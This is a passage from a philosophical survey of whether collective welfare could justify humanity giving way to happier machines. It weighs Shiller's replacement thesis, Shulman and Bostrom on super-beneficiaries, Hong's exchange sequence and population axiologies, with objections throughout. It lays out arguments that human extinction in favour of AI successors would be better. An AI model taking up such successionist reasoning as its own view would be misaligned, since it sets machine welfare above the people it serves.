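# Whether Collective Benefit Could Justify Replacing Humanity with Machines

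## What replacement and collective benefit mean

Several philosophers have asked whether humans ought one day to give way to machines. Derek Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017) poses the question roughly as a choice facing an imagined society that knows how to build machines with minds and has a fixed stock of land, energy and labour to spend over the coming centuries. The society can spend these resources on further human generations, who will live much as people do now, with physical ailments, conflict and lifespans of about eighty years. Or it can spend them on machines that neither age nor fall ill, and whose lives go better than human lives do. Shiller argues that the society should choose the machines and let its own species end.

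Replacement means the end of the human population and the creation of machine successors that use the resources humans would have used. An asteroid that kills everyone would not count, because it leaves no successors, and neither would a society that builds happy machines but goes on having children. One variant of Shiller's proposal stops just short of replacement. In it, a society might keep a token number of people in small communities, for the sake of diversity, and give nearly everything else to the machines. In the extreme case, each machine would be a super-beneficiary, a being that turns resources into welfare far more efficiently than a human can.

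Nobody knows whether such machines are possible. Shiller assumes that artificial minds could match natural ones in every way that matters morally, and concedes that the part about consciousness is perhaps his most controversial assumption. But even without knowing whether a society could build these machines, we can ask what it should do if it could.

### Welfare and the theories that count it

Welfare, which philosophers also call "well-being", is how well a life goes for the one who lives it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* illustrates the "for" with a Vermeer painting, whose serenity is a kind of goodness but is not good for the painting. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Hedonists say it is the balance of pleasure over pain, desire theorists say it is getting what one wants, and others list goods such as knowledge and friendship. According to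 the same entry, the most common view is that one account applies to every individual whose life can go well or badly, including animals and perhaps AI. The claim that machines would have better lives than humans depends on this view, or at least on some common scale for comparing the two.

Welfarism is the view that the value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it. A welfarist sees no loss when a language dies out if nobody is ever worse off. Impartiality requires that equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them, so an hour's relief from toothache counts the same for a stranger as for one's own daughter. *Types of Utilitarianism*, a chapter of an online textbook that the philosopher Chappell co-wrote, applies this requirement across nationalities, periods and species, and its wording would not exclude a machine. Consequentialism is the view that whether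 an act is right depends only on how good its outcome is. For a consequentialist, breaking a promise is wrong if keeping it would have turned out better, but not merely because a promise was made.

Utilitarianism puts these together and adds that welfare can be summed across individuals, so improving five lives by some amount is five times as good as improving one life by that amount. Utilitarians disagree about how to compare populations of different sizes. A total utilitarian wants the greatest sum of welfare, including that of beings who do not yet exist, while an average utilitarian wants the highest welfare per individual. Given a choice between ten people at welfare level 8 and twenty at level 5, the total utilitarian prefers the twenty, because their welfare sums to 100 rather than 80, and the average utilitarian prefers the ten. Likewise, a vast population of machines, each slightly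 less happy than a human, would have higher total welfare than a human population but lower average welfare. A theory that ranks outcomes in which different individuals, or different numbers of individuals, exist is called a population axiology.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven separate claims and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. A person who dislikes the conclusions of the whole theory can therefore reject one claim and keep others. Much of the argument about replacement is over which claim to reject.

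### Four kinds of replacement

Every replacement ends in a world with machines and no humans, but how the humans disappear can vary greatly.

Somebody might kill people to free the resources they use. Forcing people to stay childless is similar, since they are still replaced against their will, even though nobody dies early. *Why I am not a successionist*, an essay against successionism (the view that AI should, or may rightly, take humanity's place), rejects both sterilising and killing one's relatives to make room for smarter, kinder and happier people.

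Shiller proposes that humanity die out voluntarily, without suicide or force against the wishes of living people. He describes two routes. In one, a generation raises artificial progeny instead of human children. In the other, humanity dwindles, with each generation much smaller than the one before. The last humans would have each other and the machines for company. Keeping the process voluntary would be difficult, though. Shiller does not claim that anyone should be barred from having natural children, and if nobody is, humanity ends only if practically everyone agrees, generation after generation. Even a comfortable majority in favor of extinction would not be enough, because some people would still want grandchildren.

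Gradual displacement needs no such agreement, because nobody decides on the outcome. A firm gives a job to a machine, land and power become more expensive as machines bid for them, and a couple has one child instead of two. Each step has its own local reason, and each person involved may have consented to their own step, but after enough steps no humans are left. Displacement is hard to judge because it can happen without violence and without people's consent to humanity's end.

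Lastly, humans might turn into something else. People could alter their genes or swap parts of their bodies for machinery until their descendants were no longer human in any ordinary sense. Shiller considers improving humans as an alternative to replacing them and doubts that it would do as well. He argues that human bodies did not evolve to be easy to fix, so building new lives without our defects will most likely be easier than ridding ourselves of them, and that even a perfected human would need food and space. *Why I am not a successionist* also distinguishes an extremely gradual improvement of humans from replacement by "superior" beings. Whether transformation is a kind of replacement depends on whether anyone ceases to exist in the process. If the same people live through the change, nobody has been replaced. If the process ends one person and starts another, it is killing. If the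 change happens only between parents and children, it looks more like dying out.

### Whose benefit

"Collective human benefit" has at least four readings, and some invented figures show how far apart they lie. A society has 100 members. If it carries on, they live at welfare level 70, and 1,000 more humans follow them, also at 70. If it chooses to die out, the 100 do slightly better, at 72, because they spend nothing on raising children, and 5,000 machines follow at level 95. Leave out animals, and also the dead, whose lives are the same either way. The totals are then:

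| Whose welfare | Humans carry on | Machines take over |
|---|---|---|
| People now alive | 7,000 | 7,200 |
| All humans, from now on | 77,000 | 7,200 |
| All sentient beings, from now on | 77,000 | 482,200 |

The narrowest reading of collective benefit counts only people now alive. It appeals to those who hold a person-affecting view, on which an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone. The two-point gain in the example could as easily be a loss. Shiller grants that one might imagine the last generation anguished and lonely but replies that it need not be, which is a prediction about how people would feel.

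Extending this to the welfare of all humans who will ever live reverses the result in the table, but only if welfare is summed. The average human does better if the machines take over, at 72 against 70. Who belongs to "all humans who will ever live" also depends on the choice itself. If the society dies out, the set includes only 100 more lives, and it would be true that every one of them went well. The comparison in the table counts the 1,000 missing lives as a loss, which needs a justification.

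The table omits the good of humanity as a group because its figures do not determine it. We speak of what is good for a family or a firm, and humanity might also have a good of its own. *What Is Group Well-Being?* (Wiland 2022) sorts the ways in which a group's well-being could relate to that of its members. An eliminativist denies that groups fare well or badly at all. That seems right for a crowd waiting outside a shop before it opens, since only the individual people in it could be better or worse off. On a reductive account, a group's well-being is some mathematical function of its members' well-being, but it is hard to say which function. If one sums, a billion people with superb lives make a worse-off group than some much larger number whose lives are barely good. Averaging also gives odd results. In an example Wiland takes from the philosopher Ben Bradley, ninety-nine unhappy people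 plus George, who is extraordinarily well off, can have a higher average than a hundred people who are all doing moderately well.

On Wiland's other two accounts, a group's well-being depends less on the well-being of its members. On the partialist account, it depends on their well-being and something else, such as the group's success in its mission. On the independent account, it doesn't depend on their well-being at all, so how well a company is doing depends on its profits and market share, whatever its employees' lives are like.

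It is unsettled which of these fits humanity. Humanity has no stated mission and no procedure for making decisions, so in those respects it resembles the crowd more than the company. *Group well-being and the consciousness requirement* (Takahashi 2026) defends the idea that groups have well-being, partly on the ground that firms and charities have aims, which are close to desires and can be satisfied or frustrated. But the defence covers only organised groups with some way of making decisions, and Takahashi stays neutral about other groups.

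*The Group Well-Being of an Animal Species* distinguishes supporting a species' survival and functioning from promoting the aggregate welfare of its members. It defends a third account, on which the group's good is what benefits individuals taken together and considered as part of the species. If we apply these accounts to humans, the choice among them matters a lot. If the good of humanity is its survival, replacement harms it by definition, however well everyone fares. If it is the aggregate welfare of its members, the group reading is the same as the reading that counts all humans.

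A group's well-being may also matter on the narrow reading. Wiland argues that a person's well-being might depend in part on that of the groups she belongs to, so that she is worse off simply because her nation is deteriorating. If that is true of humanity, the last generation would lose something by belonging to a species that is dying out, even if they lived in perfect comfort, and the 72 in the invented case would be too high.

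The widest reading counts every sentient being, though it is a stretch to call that human benefit. It is included because impartiality leads to it. Once the machines' welfare counts as much as anyone's, it makes up most of the total. Wild animals are sentient too, so this reading puts more than humanity at stake. Shiller mentions in passing a stronger thesis, which he finds about as plausible, that we should end all animal life on Earth and give its resources to artificial creatures, because so much of that life consists of suffering.

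### Better, permitted, required

Suppose a woman can give one of her kidneys to a stranger, and the outcome is better if she does, since the stranger lives and she loses comparatively little. On the ordinary view, she may give it but doesn't have to, and a surgeon may not take it from her while she sleeps, though the stranger would benefit just as much. On this view, what people may or must do can differ even when the ranking of outcomes is the same.

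Someone could claim that a world of machines would be a better outcome than a world of people, that people would be permitted to bring it about, or, more strongly, that they would be required to. The terms "license" and "justify" concern permission. A ranking of outcomes cannot settle whether replacement is permitted without a theory that connects how good an outcome is with what people may do.

Maximizing utilitarianism ties what is right most closely to what is best. The act that produces the most welfare is right and all others are wrong, so if replacement is best, it is required, and carrying on is wrong. *Types of Utilitarianism* warns that this formula can mislead even about what utilitarians think. In its example, Sophie can save nobody, save 999 people at great personal sacrifice, or save 1,000 at a still greater one, and the formula labels saving the 999 "wrong" along with doing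 nothing. A satisficing utilitarian calls an act right if it produces enough welfare, and so might permit both replacement and survival. A scalar utilitarian draws no sharp line between right and wrong, only degrees of reason to act; the chapter calls this the more popular version among leading utilitarians today. Chappell would keep all three, for different senses of "should". Ideally Sophie should save the 1,000, but saving 999 may be minimally acceptable, and the difference between those two is trivial compared with the difference between saving 999 and saving none. Someone who ranks the machines' world first could likewise say that humanity's carrying on is acceptable. But whether carrying on is more like saving 999 people or saving nobody depends on how much welfare it forgoes, and in the invented figures it forgoes most of it.

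Shiller deliberately leaves open whether humanity is obliged to replace itself. He allows that a species that declined to do so may have done nothing wrong, and says only that replacement is "the good and decent thing for us to do". He also writes that a right to reproductive autonomy may give people "final moral license" to decide what kind of children to have, which would include a license to refuse replacement. That license is compatible with a license to replace humanity, but not with a requirement to do so.

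Welfarism, impartiality and consequentialism each have considerable appeal, and each can be stated without reference to human beings. Suppose that machines could have better lives than humans on the same resources. Would a world of machines then be better than a world of people, and if so, better for whom? Would that permit or require anyone to bring it about, and would the answer depend on whether it happened by killing, agreement, drift or transformation? A defender of humanity who answers no has to say which premise is false or which step does not follow.

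## The argument that total welfare favours replacement

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Robert Nozick (1974) imagined a "utility monster" that gains far more welfare from each person sacrificed to it than the victim loses. If only total welfare matters, each sacrifice is an improvement, and people should continue until they have all gone into "the monster's maw". Nozick thought this conclusion unacceptable and an embarrassment for utilitarians. He also suggested that humans might be the monsters in relation to animals, as "utility devourers" who always gain more from an animal's death than the animal loses.

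In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) recall the philosopher Derek Parfit's reply that it is hard to imagine a life millions of times more worth living than the best human life. Parfit added that large numbers of people would give a similar result, since a population can be any size.

Nozick's monster feeds on people who already exist. The argument for replacement is mostly about which beings to bring into existence, so nobody has to be fed to anything. It has five premises and a conclusion:

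1. The value of an outcome depends only on the welfare of the individuals in it.
2. Equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.
3. Creating a good life makes an outcome better, by as much as the welfare in that life.
4. Machines could produce more welfare than humans from the same resources.
5. Humans and machines compete for the same limited resources.
6. So the best outcome within reach contains machines and no humans.

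Welfarism, impartiality and the claim about creating good lives together determine how a total utilitarian ranks outcomes. The claims about efficiency and competition are empirical, and they imply that a population of machines ranks highest.

### Taking the premises away

Suppose that welfarism is false, and that the survival of human languages and traditions matters in its own right. Replacement then involves a loss that the machines' happiness does not automatically make up for, but replacement might still be better overall. Anyone who opposes replacement on these grounds must also claim that the loss outweighs the welfare gained, or that no amount of welfare could outweigh the loss.

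Anyone who rejects impartiality also has to say how much more human welfare counts. If machines get 1,000 times as much welfare from the same resources, counting human welfare a hundred times over does not change the result. To change it, human welfare would have to count more than 1,000 times as much as the same amount of machine welfare.

Many people doubt that creating a good life makes the world better. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, states their view as a Neutrality Principle, on which adding a person while leaving everyone else as well off as before makes an outcome neither better nor worse. If so, the happiness that machines would have is no reason to create them, but the happiness of future humans is also no reason for humanity to continue. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that this objection no longer applies once the machines exist. The choice is then about how to divide resources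 among existing beings, and people who are neutral about creating happy beings still think it good to make existing ones happy.

The efficiency premise could fail in two ways. First, machines might get no more welfare than humans from the same resources. If both got the same amount, a total utilitarian would have no preference between them, and if humans got more, the same reasoning would favour replacing machines with people. Second, machines might be the better use of some resources but not all. Shulman and Bostrom include a similar condition in the simple utilitarian verdict on a world that already contains super-beneficiaries, which is that we should transfer everything to them and let humanity perish "if we are no longer instrumentally useful". If a few humans added more to the machines' welfare than the machines could gain from the resources those humans used, the best world would keep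 those few.

If humans and machines don't compete for resources, a total utilitarian has no reason to want the humans gone. Suppose there are 1,000 machines with welfare 100 each and 100 humans with welfare 1 each. The machines alone have a total welfare of 100,000, and including the humans raises it to 100,100. The world with both is better, because even a modestly happy human adds to the total. Replacement would increase total welfare only if the resources that sustain the humans could sustain more machines instead.

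How fiercely humans and machines would compete is partly an empirical question. Shulman and Bostrom describe how they could compete through wages. If firms keep producing machine workers until each one earns only what it costs to run, wages will fall towards that level, which may be too little for a human to live on. Shiller (2026), however, argues in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* that computing power is unlikely to be a hard limit on the number of such systems by 2050, and that people's interest in having them and comfort with them will matter more. If so, a family that gave up its house and farmland would not bring any more machines into existence. But a total utilitarian ranking possible worlds would not limit the number of machines to what consumers want. As long as somebody could run another happy machine on the energy that a human uses, keeping the human means forgoing that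 machine's welfare.

### How a digital mind could exceed a human

Shulman and Bostrom's paper is the fullest defence of the efficiency premise. They list nine ways in which a digital mind (one that runs on computer hardware) might get more welfare than a human from the same resources. All nine depend on machines being capable of welfare.

The most basic reason total welfare might favour replacement is that digital minds would be easy to copy. Anyone with the hardware can copy software exactly and almost at once, so digital minds could multiply as much in a fraction of a human lifetime as humans do in centuries. Each copy would also cost little to maintain, since it needs no housing or transport and does not age or catch diseases. As an illustration, Shulman and Bostrom suppose that the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, which would give 120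 months of life instead of one.

*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that this conflates individuals with groups. A super-beneficiary is by definition a single being, but easy copying only makes the copies collectively outweigh the humans, without making any one copy better off. The objection seems right about the definition. It makes no difference to a total utilitarian, who cares how much welfare a given amount of energy yields, not how many minds share it. It does matter on an average view, because a thousand copies, each as happy as a human, have the same average welfare as one human.

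Forecasts of how large such populations could be are rough. Shiller estimates that hundreds of millions of digital minds could exist by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, with an uncertainty of several orders of magnitude. He counts systems with observable traits such as stable goals, a coherent personality and flexible intelligence, whether or not they feel anything. For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Caviola and Saad (2025) asked 67 experts about computer systems that do have subjective experience and at least roughly a human's capacity for welfare. The median forecast was that, if the first such system is created by 2040 and is based on machine learning, digital minds will match the collective welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years of its creation. Most of the experts expected this capacity to come mainly from the number of minds, and doubted that minds with more than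 1,000 times a human's capacity would contribute much of the total within ten years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

A digital mind might also live faster. Computer clocks tick millions of times faster than neurons fire, and Shulman and Bostrom think it likely that digital minds with humanlike abilities could think at least thousands of times faster than we do. Such a mind could fit thousands of years of experience into one calendar year, and they argue that we should count the experienced years. Frank Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, notes that not everyone agrees that more subjective years mean more welfare. Speed also requires hardware. At moderate speeds, running a mind twice as fast takes roughly twice as much, and the extra hardware could instead run a second copy. So speed adds little to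 the welfare that a given stock of computers can produce, but it puts more of that welfare into a single life. This matters to anyone who cares only about existing individuals, because speeding up an existing mind can benefit it.

Human enjoyment is limited by hunger, libido, boredom and tolerance, which evolved because they helped our ancestors to reproduce. An engineered mind need not have these limits and could spend far more of its time enjoying itself. More speculatively, its pleasures might be more intense than any a human brain can have. Shulman and Bostrom reason that an animal can lose much more in a moment than it can gain. A few seconds in a fire may end its chance of having any more offspring, whereas no single meal matters nearly as much, so natural selection favoured overwhelming pain more than overwhelming pleasure. A designer could make the best pleasures as intense as the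 worst pains. This argument makes it plausible that human pleasure falls short of what is possible, but gives little indication of how far.

If welfare consists in getting what one wants, a designer can choose wants that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom give the examples of a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars and one that wants somebody to press a certain red button at least once. Many philosophers would deny that satisfying such desires adds to welfare, just as they deny it for an obsessive wish to count the blades of grass on Princeton's lawns. Shulman and Bostrom reply that a designer could instead give the mind ordinary desires for love, knowledge and achievement and satisfy them in virtual reality with few resources. That reply is less persuasive to anyone who thinks virtual achievements are worth less than real ones.

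They are more cautious about the idea that machines could have stronger desires than humans. In the standard theory of choice, the strength of a desire is defined only relative to the same individual's other desires. Multiplying all the numbers that represent someone's preferences by a million doesn't change her choices. To claim that a machine wants something a million times more than a human does, one therefore needs some further basis for comparing individuals.

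On theories that list several objective goods, machines could have deeper knowledge, greater achievements and longer friendships than humans. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the routes collectively make "a fairly robust case" that super-beneficiaries will become feasible once technology is mature. Having several routes strengthens the case, since someone who rejects hedonism may still accept that cheap copying or superhuman knowledge would produce super-beneficiaries. But the routes depend on different theories of welfare, so one cannot simply multiply their gains together.

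### One human for ten machines

Hong presents a case for replacement that does not start from total utilitarianism. He assumes that the resources for one happy human life could sustain ten super-beneficiaries, machines that each have 100 times that human's welfare. He then considers a principle he calls Beneficent Replacement, under which replacing a happy human in any population with ten such machines always makes the population better, provided everyone else stays as they were.

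Suppose 100 humans use all the resources in the universe, a number Hong admits is too low. After one exchange there are 99 humans and 10 machines, and after two there are 98 humans and 20 machines. After 100 exchanges there are 1,000 machines and no humans. If Beneficent Replacement is true, each exchange produces a better population than the one before it.

The principle applies only to neighbouring worlds in the sequence. To compare the first world with the last, Hong relies on the transitivity of "better than", which means that if B is better than A, and C is better than B, then C is better than A. Repeating this step along the sequence implies that the world of 1,000 machines is better than the world of 100 humans and every mixture in between.

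A total utilitarian doesn't need the sequence, since she can compare the totals at either end, 100 and 100,000. The sequence has more force against someone who has no theory about populations. If she agrees, when asked about a single exchange, that ten superb lives are better than one happy one, the same judgment applies to all 100 exchanges.

She could give up transitivity, which *Repugnant Conclusion* (2013), an encyclopedia entry, lists as one way to escape a different puzzle about populations. She would then approve of every exchange and still hold that the world of humans is better than the world of machines. But she would have no best option, because whichever population she picked, she would think another one better. That would be the next in the sequence or, if she had reached the end, the one she started with.

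If she keeps transitivity and still denies that the machines' world is better, she has to find at least one exchange that is not an improvement. The natural candidate is the exchange that removes the last human, or the last few who could keep the species going. But to a welfarist, that exchange looks just like the others, since it also replaces one life at welfare 1 with ten at welfare 100. Hong himself rejects Beneficent Replacement, and he designed his own theory, which counts the welfare of humans as a group, to treat late exchanges as losses. He thinks almost no existing welfarist theory can do this.

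### The exchange on other axiologies

Suppose that each human has welfare 1, with zero as the point below which a life is not worth living. The figures for the whole sequence, worked out from Hong's ratios, are these:

| Exchanges made | Humans | Machines | Total welfare | Average welfare | Sum of square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| 1 | 99 | 10 | 1,099 | 10.1 | 199 |
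| 50 | 50 | 500 | 50,050 | 91 | 5,050 |
| 99 | 1 | 990 | 99,001 | 99.9 | 9,901 |
| 100 | 0 | 1,000 | 100,000 | 100 | 10,000 |

A single exchange turns a total of 1 into a total of 1,000, so total utilitarians must accept it.

Average utilitarians must accept the argument too, since average welfare rises at every step. They do not need the premise about competition, because they would prefer a world without humans even if the humans did not make the machines worse off. If 100 humans at welfare 1 live alongside 1,000 machines at welfare 100, the average is 91, and without the humans it would be 100.

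Hong's claim about the average view needs a small correction. He states Beneficent Replacement for any population, but if everyone else in a large population has an average welfare above about 111, replacing one human at 1 with ten newcomers at 100 lowers the average. This never happens in his sequence, where nobody is above 100. Even if it did, the exception would not protect humans, because an averagist would still prefer to remove the human and add no one.

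Prioritarianism also favours replacement, even though it holds that a gain in welfare matters more the worse off its recipient is, and humans are much worse off than the machines. A typical version takes the square root of each individual's welfare before adding up. A machine at 100 then counts for only ten times as much as a human at 1, instead of 100 times, but replacing one human with ten machines still raises the sum from 1 to 100. (Hong gives the square-root formula; the 100 is calculated from his ratios.) He also considers a contrived version on which welfare above the best human level counts for nothing. Even then, ten lives at that level are better than one. Prioritarians give extra weight to raising someone from a low level, and bringing ten machines from nothing to a superb life outweighs whatever one human could gain.

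On critical-level theories, a life adds value only to the extent that its welfare exceeds a fixed threshold, the critical level. A life below that level makes the outcome worse, even if it is worth living. Greaves's formula subtracts the critical level from each individual's welfare and adds up the results. If the critical level is 5, one human at welfare 1 contributes −4 and the ten machines contribute 950. The exchange remains an improvement even at much higher critical levels. At 105, for example, each machine contributes −5, for a total of −50, while the human contributes −104.

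Hong says that these theorists would accept the exchange unless their threshold is far above the welfare of the best super-beneficiaries. He doesn't give an exact figure, but if the human's welfare is 1, his ratios imply a threshold of 111. The human and the ten machines as a group then each contribute −110, so the exchange makes no difference. Above that threshold, it makes things worse. But with a threshold that high, no life in the example is good enough to be worth adding, and the best population is an empty one. Hong remarks that anyone with such a threshold should favour extinction.

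Greaves also describes variable value theories, which compromise between the total and average views. On one of these, a population's value is its average welfare multiplied by a quantity that grows with the number of individuals, quickly at first and then hardly at all. Both the average and the number rise throughout Hong's sequence, so this theory also favours the machines.

The verdicts agree because each exchange combines two changes that are hard to object to on welfarist grounds. The first replaces one human at welfare 1 with one machine at welfare 100, so the population stays the same size and someone much better off takes the human's place. The second adds nine more machines at welfare 100, which harms nobody. A welfarist who rejects the exchange must object either to replacing one individual with a happier one or to adding very good lives.

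Of the theories Hong surveys, only strong person-affecting views block Beneficent Replacement. On these views, the replacement is not an improvement, because no one in the new population is better off than they were in the old one. But these views make the two populations incomparable, so they also give no reason to think that the replacement makes the world worse.

### The Repugnant Conclusion

Total utilitarianism faces the well-known objection that it implies what Parfit called the Repugnant Conclusion, and this objection might seem to defeat the argument for replacement too. *What should we agree on about the repugnant conclusion?* (Zuber, Venkatesh, Tännsjö and colleagues, 2021) quotes Parfit's original formulation. It says that for any population of at least ten billion people who all have a very high quality of life, there must be some much larger possible population whose existence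 would be better, other things being equal, even though its members have lives that are barely worth living. For example, ten billion people at welfare 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, so on the total view any population of more than a trillion people at welfare 1 is better.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* describes how to reach the same conclusion in steps. In population A, everyone lives very well. Adding people whose lives are worth living but less good seems not to make things worse. Evening out everyone's welfare, at a level slightly above the new average but below the level in A, then seems an improvement, because it raises both average welfare and equality. The resulting population, B, is larger than A, but its members live less well. If these steps are repeated often enough, everyone's life is barely worth living, although no step seemed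 to make things worse.

Hong's sequence resembles Parfit's, and both rely on transitivity. But in Parfit's case people become more numerous and worse off, and the conclusion is repugnant because it implies that numbers can make up for the loss of everything that made the original lives so good. Hong's successors are more numerous than the humans and 100 times better off, so the argument doesn't require quantity to compensate for a loss of quality.

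Rejecting total utilitarianism because of the Repugnant Conclusion therefore does not defeat the argument for replacement. Averagism, the variable value theory that Greaves describes, and critical-level theories whose critical level is above that of a life barely worth living all avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. The figures above show that the exchange in Hong's sequence is still acceptable under all of these theories, except critical-level theories with a critical level above 111.

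In *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Parfit (2016) later tried another way to avoid it, by defending a strong form of lexical superiority, the view that some goods are so much better than others that no amount of the lesser ones could outweigh them. This view might help humanity if the machines are happy only because there are at least fourteen stars, since human friendship and knowledge might be better than any quantity of such satisfaction. But if the machines have deeper friendships and greater knowledge than humans, lexical superiority favours them.

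The Repugnant Conclusion does apply to one version of the replacement argument. Shulman and Bostrom consider how welfare might vary with the size of a mind, and think it would be something of a coincidence if human-sized minds produced welfare most efficiently. If welfare per unit of resources falls as minds get bigger, the greatest total would come from vast numbers of tiny minds, each with hardly any welfare. Replacing ten billion flourishing people with quadrillions of faintly contented programs would be very close to Parfit's case. An averagist would reject the replacement, and so would anyone who set a critical level above the welfare of the tiny minds but below that of the humans.

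## Voluntary extinction for the sake of better-off successors

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* starts from a judgement most people share, that we shouldn't ruin the planet for later generations in order to live slightly better ourselves. Shiller tries to show, without adding up anyone's welfare, that whoever accepts this should accept replacement too. He offers no theory of why we owe future generations anything. Perhaps the reason is that we should produce as many people as possible at the highest level of well-being, or perhaps it is only that we should make sure whoever does exist is as well off as possible. Since he leaves this open, his argument might persuade someone who rejects total utilitarianism.

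Shiller assumes that artificial minds could match natural ones in every way that matters morally. He also assumes that we could fairly easily spare them the defects that evolution left in us, such as ageing, cruelty and insatiable desires. He sees no reason why an engineered mind would need any of these.

### From not harming to benefiting

Suppose a society can either conserve its soil and fuel or use them up. If it conserves them, its current members and the people alive two centuries later will all live at welfare 70. If it uses them up, its current members will live at 72 and the people alive two centuries later at 40. Using them up seems plainly wrong, but it is hard to say whom it wrongs. The choice affects where people work, whom they meet and when they conceive, so after two centuries the two policies will have produced entirely different populations. The people living at 40 would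 never have existed if the society had conserved. As long as their lives are worth living, they are no worse off than they would otherwise have been. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem.

Shiller's principles are meant to hold even if our choices affect who will exist in the future. His Future Nonmaleficence Principle is that we should not improve our own well-being by sacrificing far more of future generations' well-being. It rules out using up the soil, although nobody in the depleted world could complain of having been made worse off. His Future Beneficence Principle is that we should greatly improve the well-being of future generations when we can do so with comparatively little sacrifice.

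The Nonmaleficence Principle is the easier of the two to accept, but Shiller argues that anyone who accepts it will find it hard to deny the other. One way to separate them is to say that harming people is doing something to them, whereas failing to benefit them is merely allowing them to live less well. Shiller finds this distinction suspect. He thinks it seems plausible because of the difference between intending a result and merely foreseeing it, which is irrelevant here because neither principle mentions intentions. Another way is to say that it is wrong to lower people's well-being but permissible not to raise it. But the people living at a well-being level of 40 were never at 70, so the society did not lower anyone's well-being. Its mistake must have been to choose a lower level over a higher one, and a society that declines to create happier successors makes the same choice.

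One could still measure harm against the course that history is already on, so that it is wrong to change that course for the worse but not wrong to leave it alone. Shiller doubts that any such course exists when the whole shape of the future depends on what we choose. The proposal is also hard to apply to his own example, global warming. A society that has burned coal for a century is already on course for a hotter planet, so it doesn't change course by burning more. Condemning it for continuing would require a different measure of harm.

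I think a better response is available to defenders of humanity, which is to condemn depletion for a different reason.

 

We may owe later generations a decent life, and a life at a welfare level of 40 on exhausted soil may fall short of that, while ordinary human lives do not. On this view, depletion would be wrong but declining to be replaced would not. Shiller calls human lives "quite suboptimal", but a life can be far from the best possible and still be good enough. However, the view would also permit a society to lower its descendants' welfare from 200 to 100 for a trivial gain, provided that 100 is enough. Its defenders therefore have to give up the Nonmaleficence Principle in its general form, though they can still condemn the ruin of the planet. Many people would find giving up the general principle easier than accepting replacement.

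Shiller has another argument for linking the principles. Most large policies have both good and bad effects on the far future. An irrigation scheme might feed a region for centuries and also leave some of its land too salty to farm. If harms to later generations counted and benefits did not, we could hardly adopt any such policy, so benefits must have some weight. This shows that benefits can offset the harms that come with them, but not that benefits alone give us a reason to make sacrifices, which the case for replacement requires.

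### Choosing the best child

The philosopher Julian Savulescu argues that parents should select, from the children they could have, the one whose life they expect to go best, or at least as well as any other's. He calls this principle procreative beneficence, and he had medical choices about reproduction in mind. The non-identity problem arises here too, because a couple who pick a healthy embryo over one with a disease bring a different child into existence rather than curing one.

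Shiller adds artificial progeny to the options and thinks it irrelevant that they would be made of silicon. If their lives would go better, the same reasoning favours them. He says that Savulescu's principle would largely suffice in place of his own, but he prefers his own because every later generation, not only the next, provides reasons for replacement. If the machines could sustain a utopia for ever, its advantages would keep accruing.

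The parallel is weakest in what the parents give up. A couple choosing among embryos have a biological child whichever one they pick, but a couple who choose a machine forgo the human child they would have had. If every couple does so, no more human children will be born.

### The thesis and its limits

Shiller's Artificial Replacement Thesis is that once we can design creatures who live significantly better lives than we do and use resources more efficiently, we should engineer our own extinction and devote the resources to them. He has in mind a voluntary, gradual extinction, without force or suicide, and leaves open whether we are obliged to bring it about.

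People disagree about voluntary extinction even when no successors are involved. Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, distinguishes three families of view. On equivalence views, extinction is only as bad as the way it comes about, so it would not be bad if everyone freely chose to have no children. On further-loss views, the absence of later people is an additional loss. Torres quotes the utilitarian Henry Sidgwick, who thought a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes". Pro-extinctionists think a world without humans would be better, but most reject any way of getting there that involves suffering or early death.

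Adding happy machines affects these views differently. An equivalence theorist who saw nothing bad in voluntary extinction would still see nothing bad in it, but would have no obvious reason to recommend it. For a total utilitarian like Sidgwick, who minds the lost happiness, happier machines could turn extinction from a crime into an improvement. People who mind the loss of art or unfinished human projects would want to know whether the machines cared about those things.

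### Whether giving up all descendants is a small cost

The Future Beneficence Principle applies only if we would lose comparatively little, and Shiller accepts that humanity would have to be able to die out in relative comfort. Whether the loss is small depends on what we compare it with. In the invented society described earlier, 100 people either carry on at welfare 70 and have 1,000 human successors at the same level, or die out and leave 5,000 machines at 95. Suppose that dying out also halves the last generation's welfare, to 35. Together they lose 3,500, which is less than one percent of the 405,000 rise in the total welfare of those who come later. But each of the last humans loses 35, while the level at which later beings live rises by only 25, so on that comparison the loss is not small at all.

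Shiller doesn't say whether we should sum welfare across individuals, so it is unclear when his condition holds. If we do sum, the condition rules out very little, because a utopia lasting forever would outweigh almost anything one generation could suffer, including the anguish and loneliness that he says need not occur.

Part of the harm would be the loss felt by the last generation, which machines could arguably reduce. In *Why we should create artificial offspring*, Danaher starts from the philosopher Samuel Scheffler's idea that our lives draw much of their meaning from the people who will live after us, and argues that these successors need not be human. They would have to perceive the world much as we do, hold similar values and pursue similar plans. Artificial successors might even be a more reliable source of meaning than human children, since they would be less vulnerable to disease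 and infirmity.

If Danaher is right, giving up human descendants would be a smaller loss than it seems, but only if the machines are a lot like us. One of his examples is a person who devotes her life to curing cancer. Her work would lose some of its meaning if nobody were left to need the cure, and machines that never get ill wouldn't need it either. His argument is also about creating artificial offspring, which people could do while still having human children.

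### Three objections

Shiller considers the objection that imperfection makes our lives better, because an achievement means more when it was difficult and might have failed. He grants that obstacles can improve a life but thinks it very unlikely that humans happen to have the right amount of misery. Parents don't teach their children to manage money badly so that being solvent will mean more to them later. And if some imperfections, such as a hopeless love life or a gambling problem, are good for the people who have them, we could build them into the machines.

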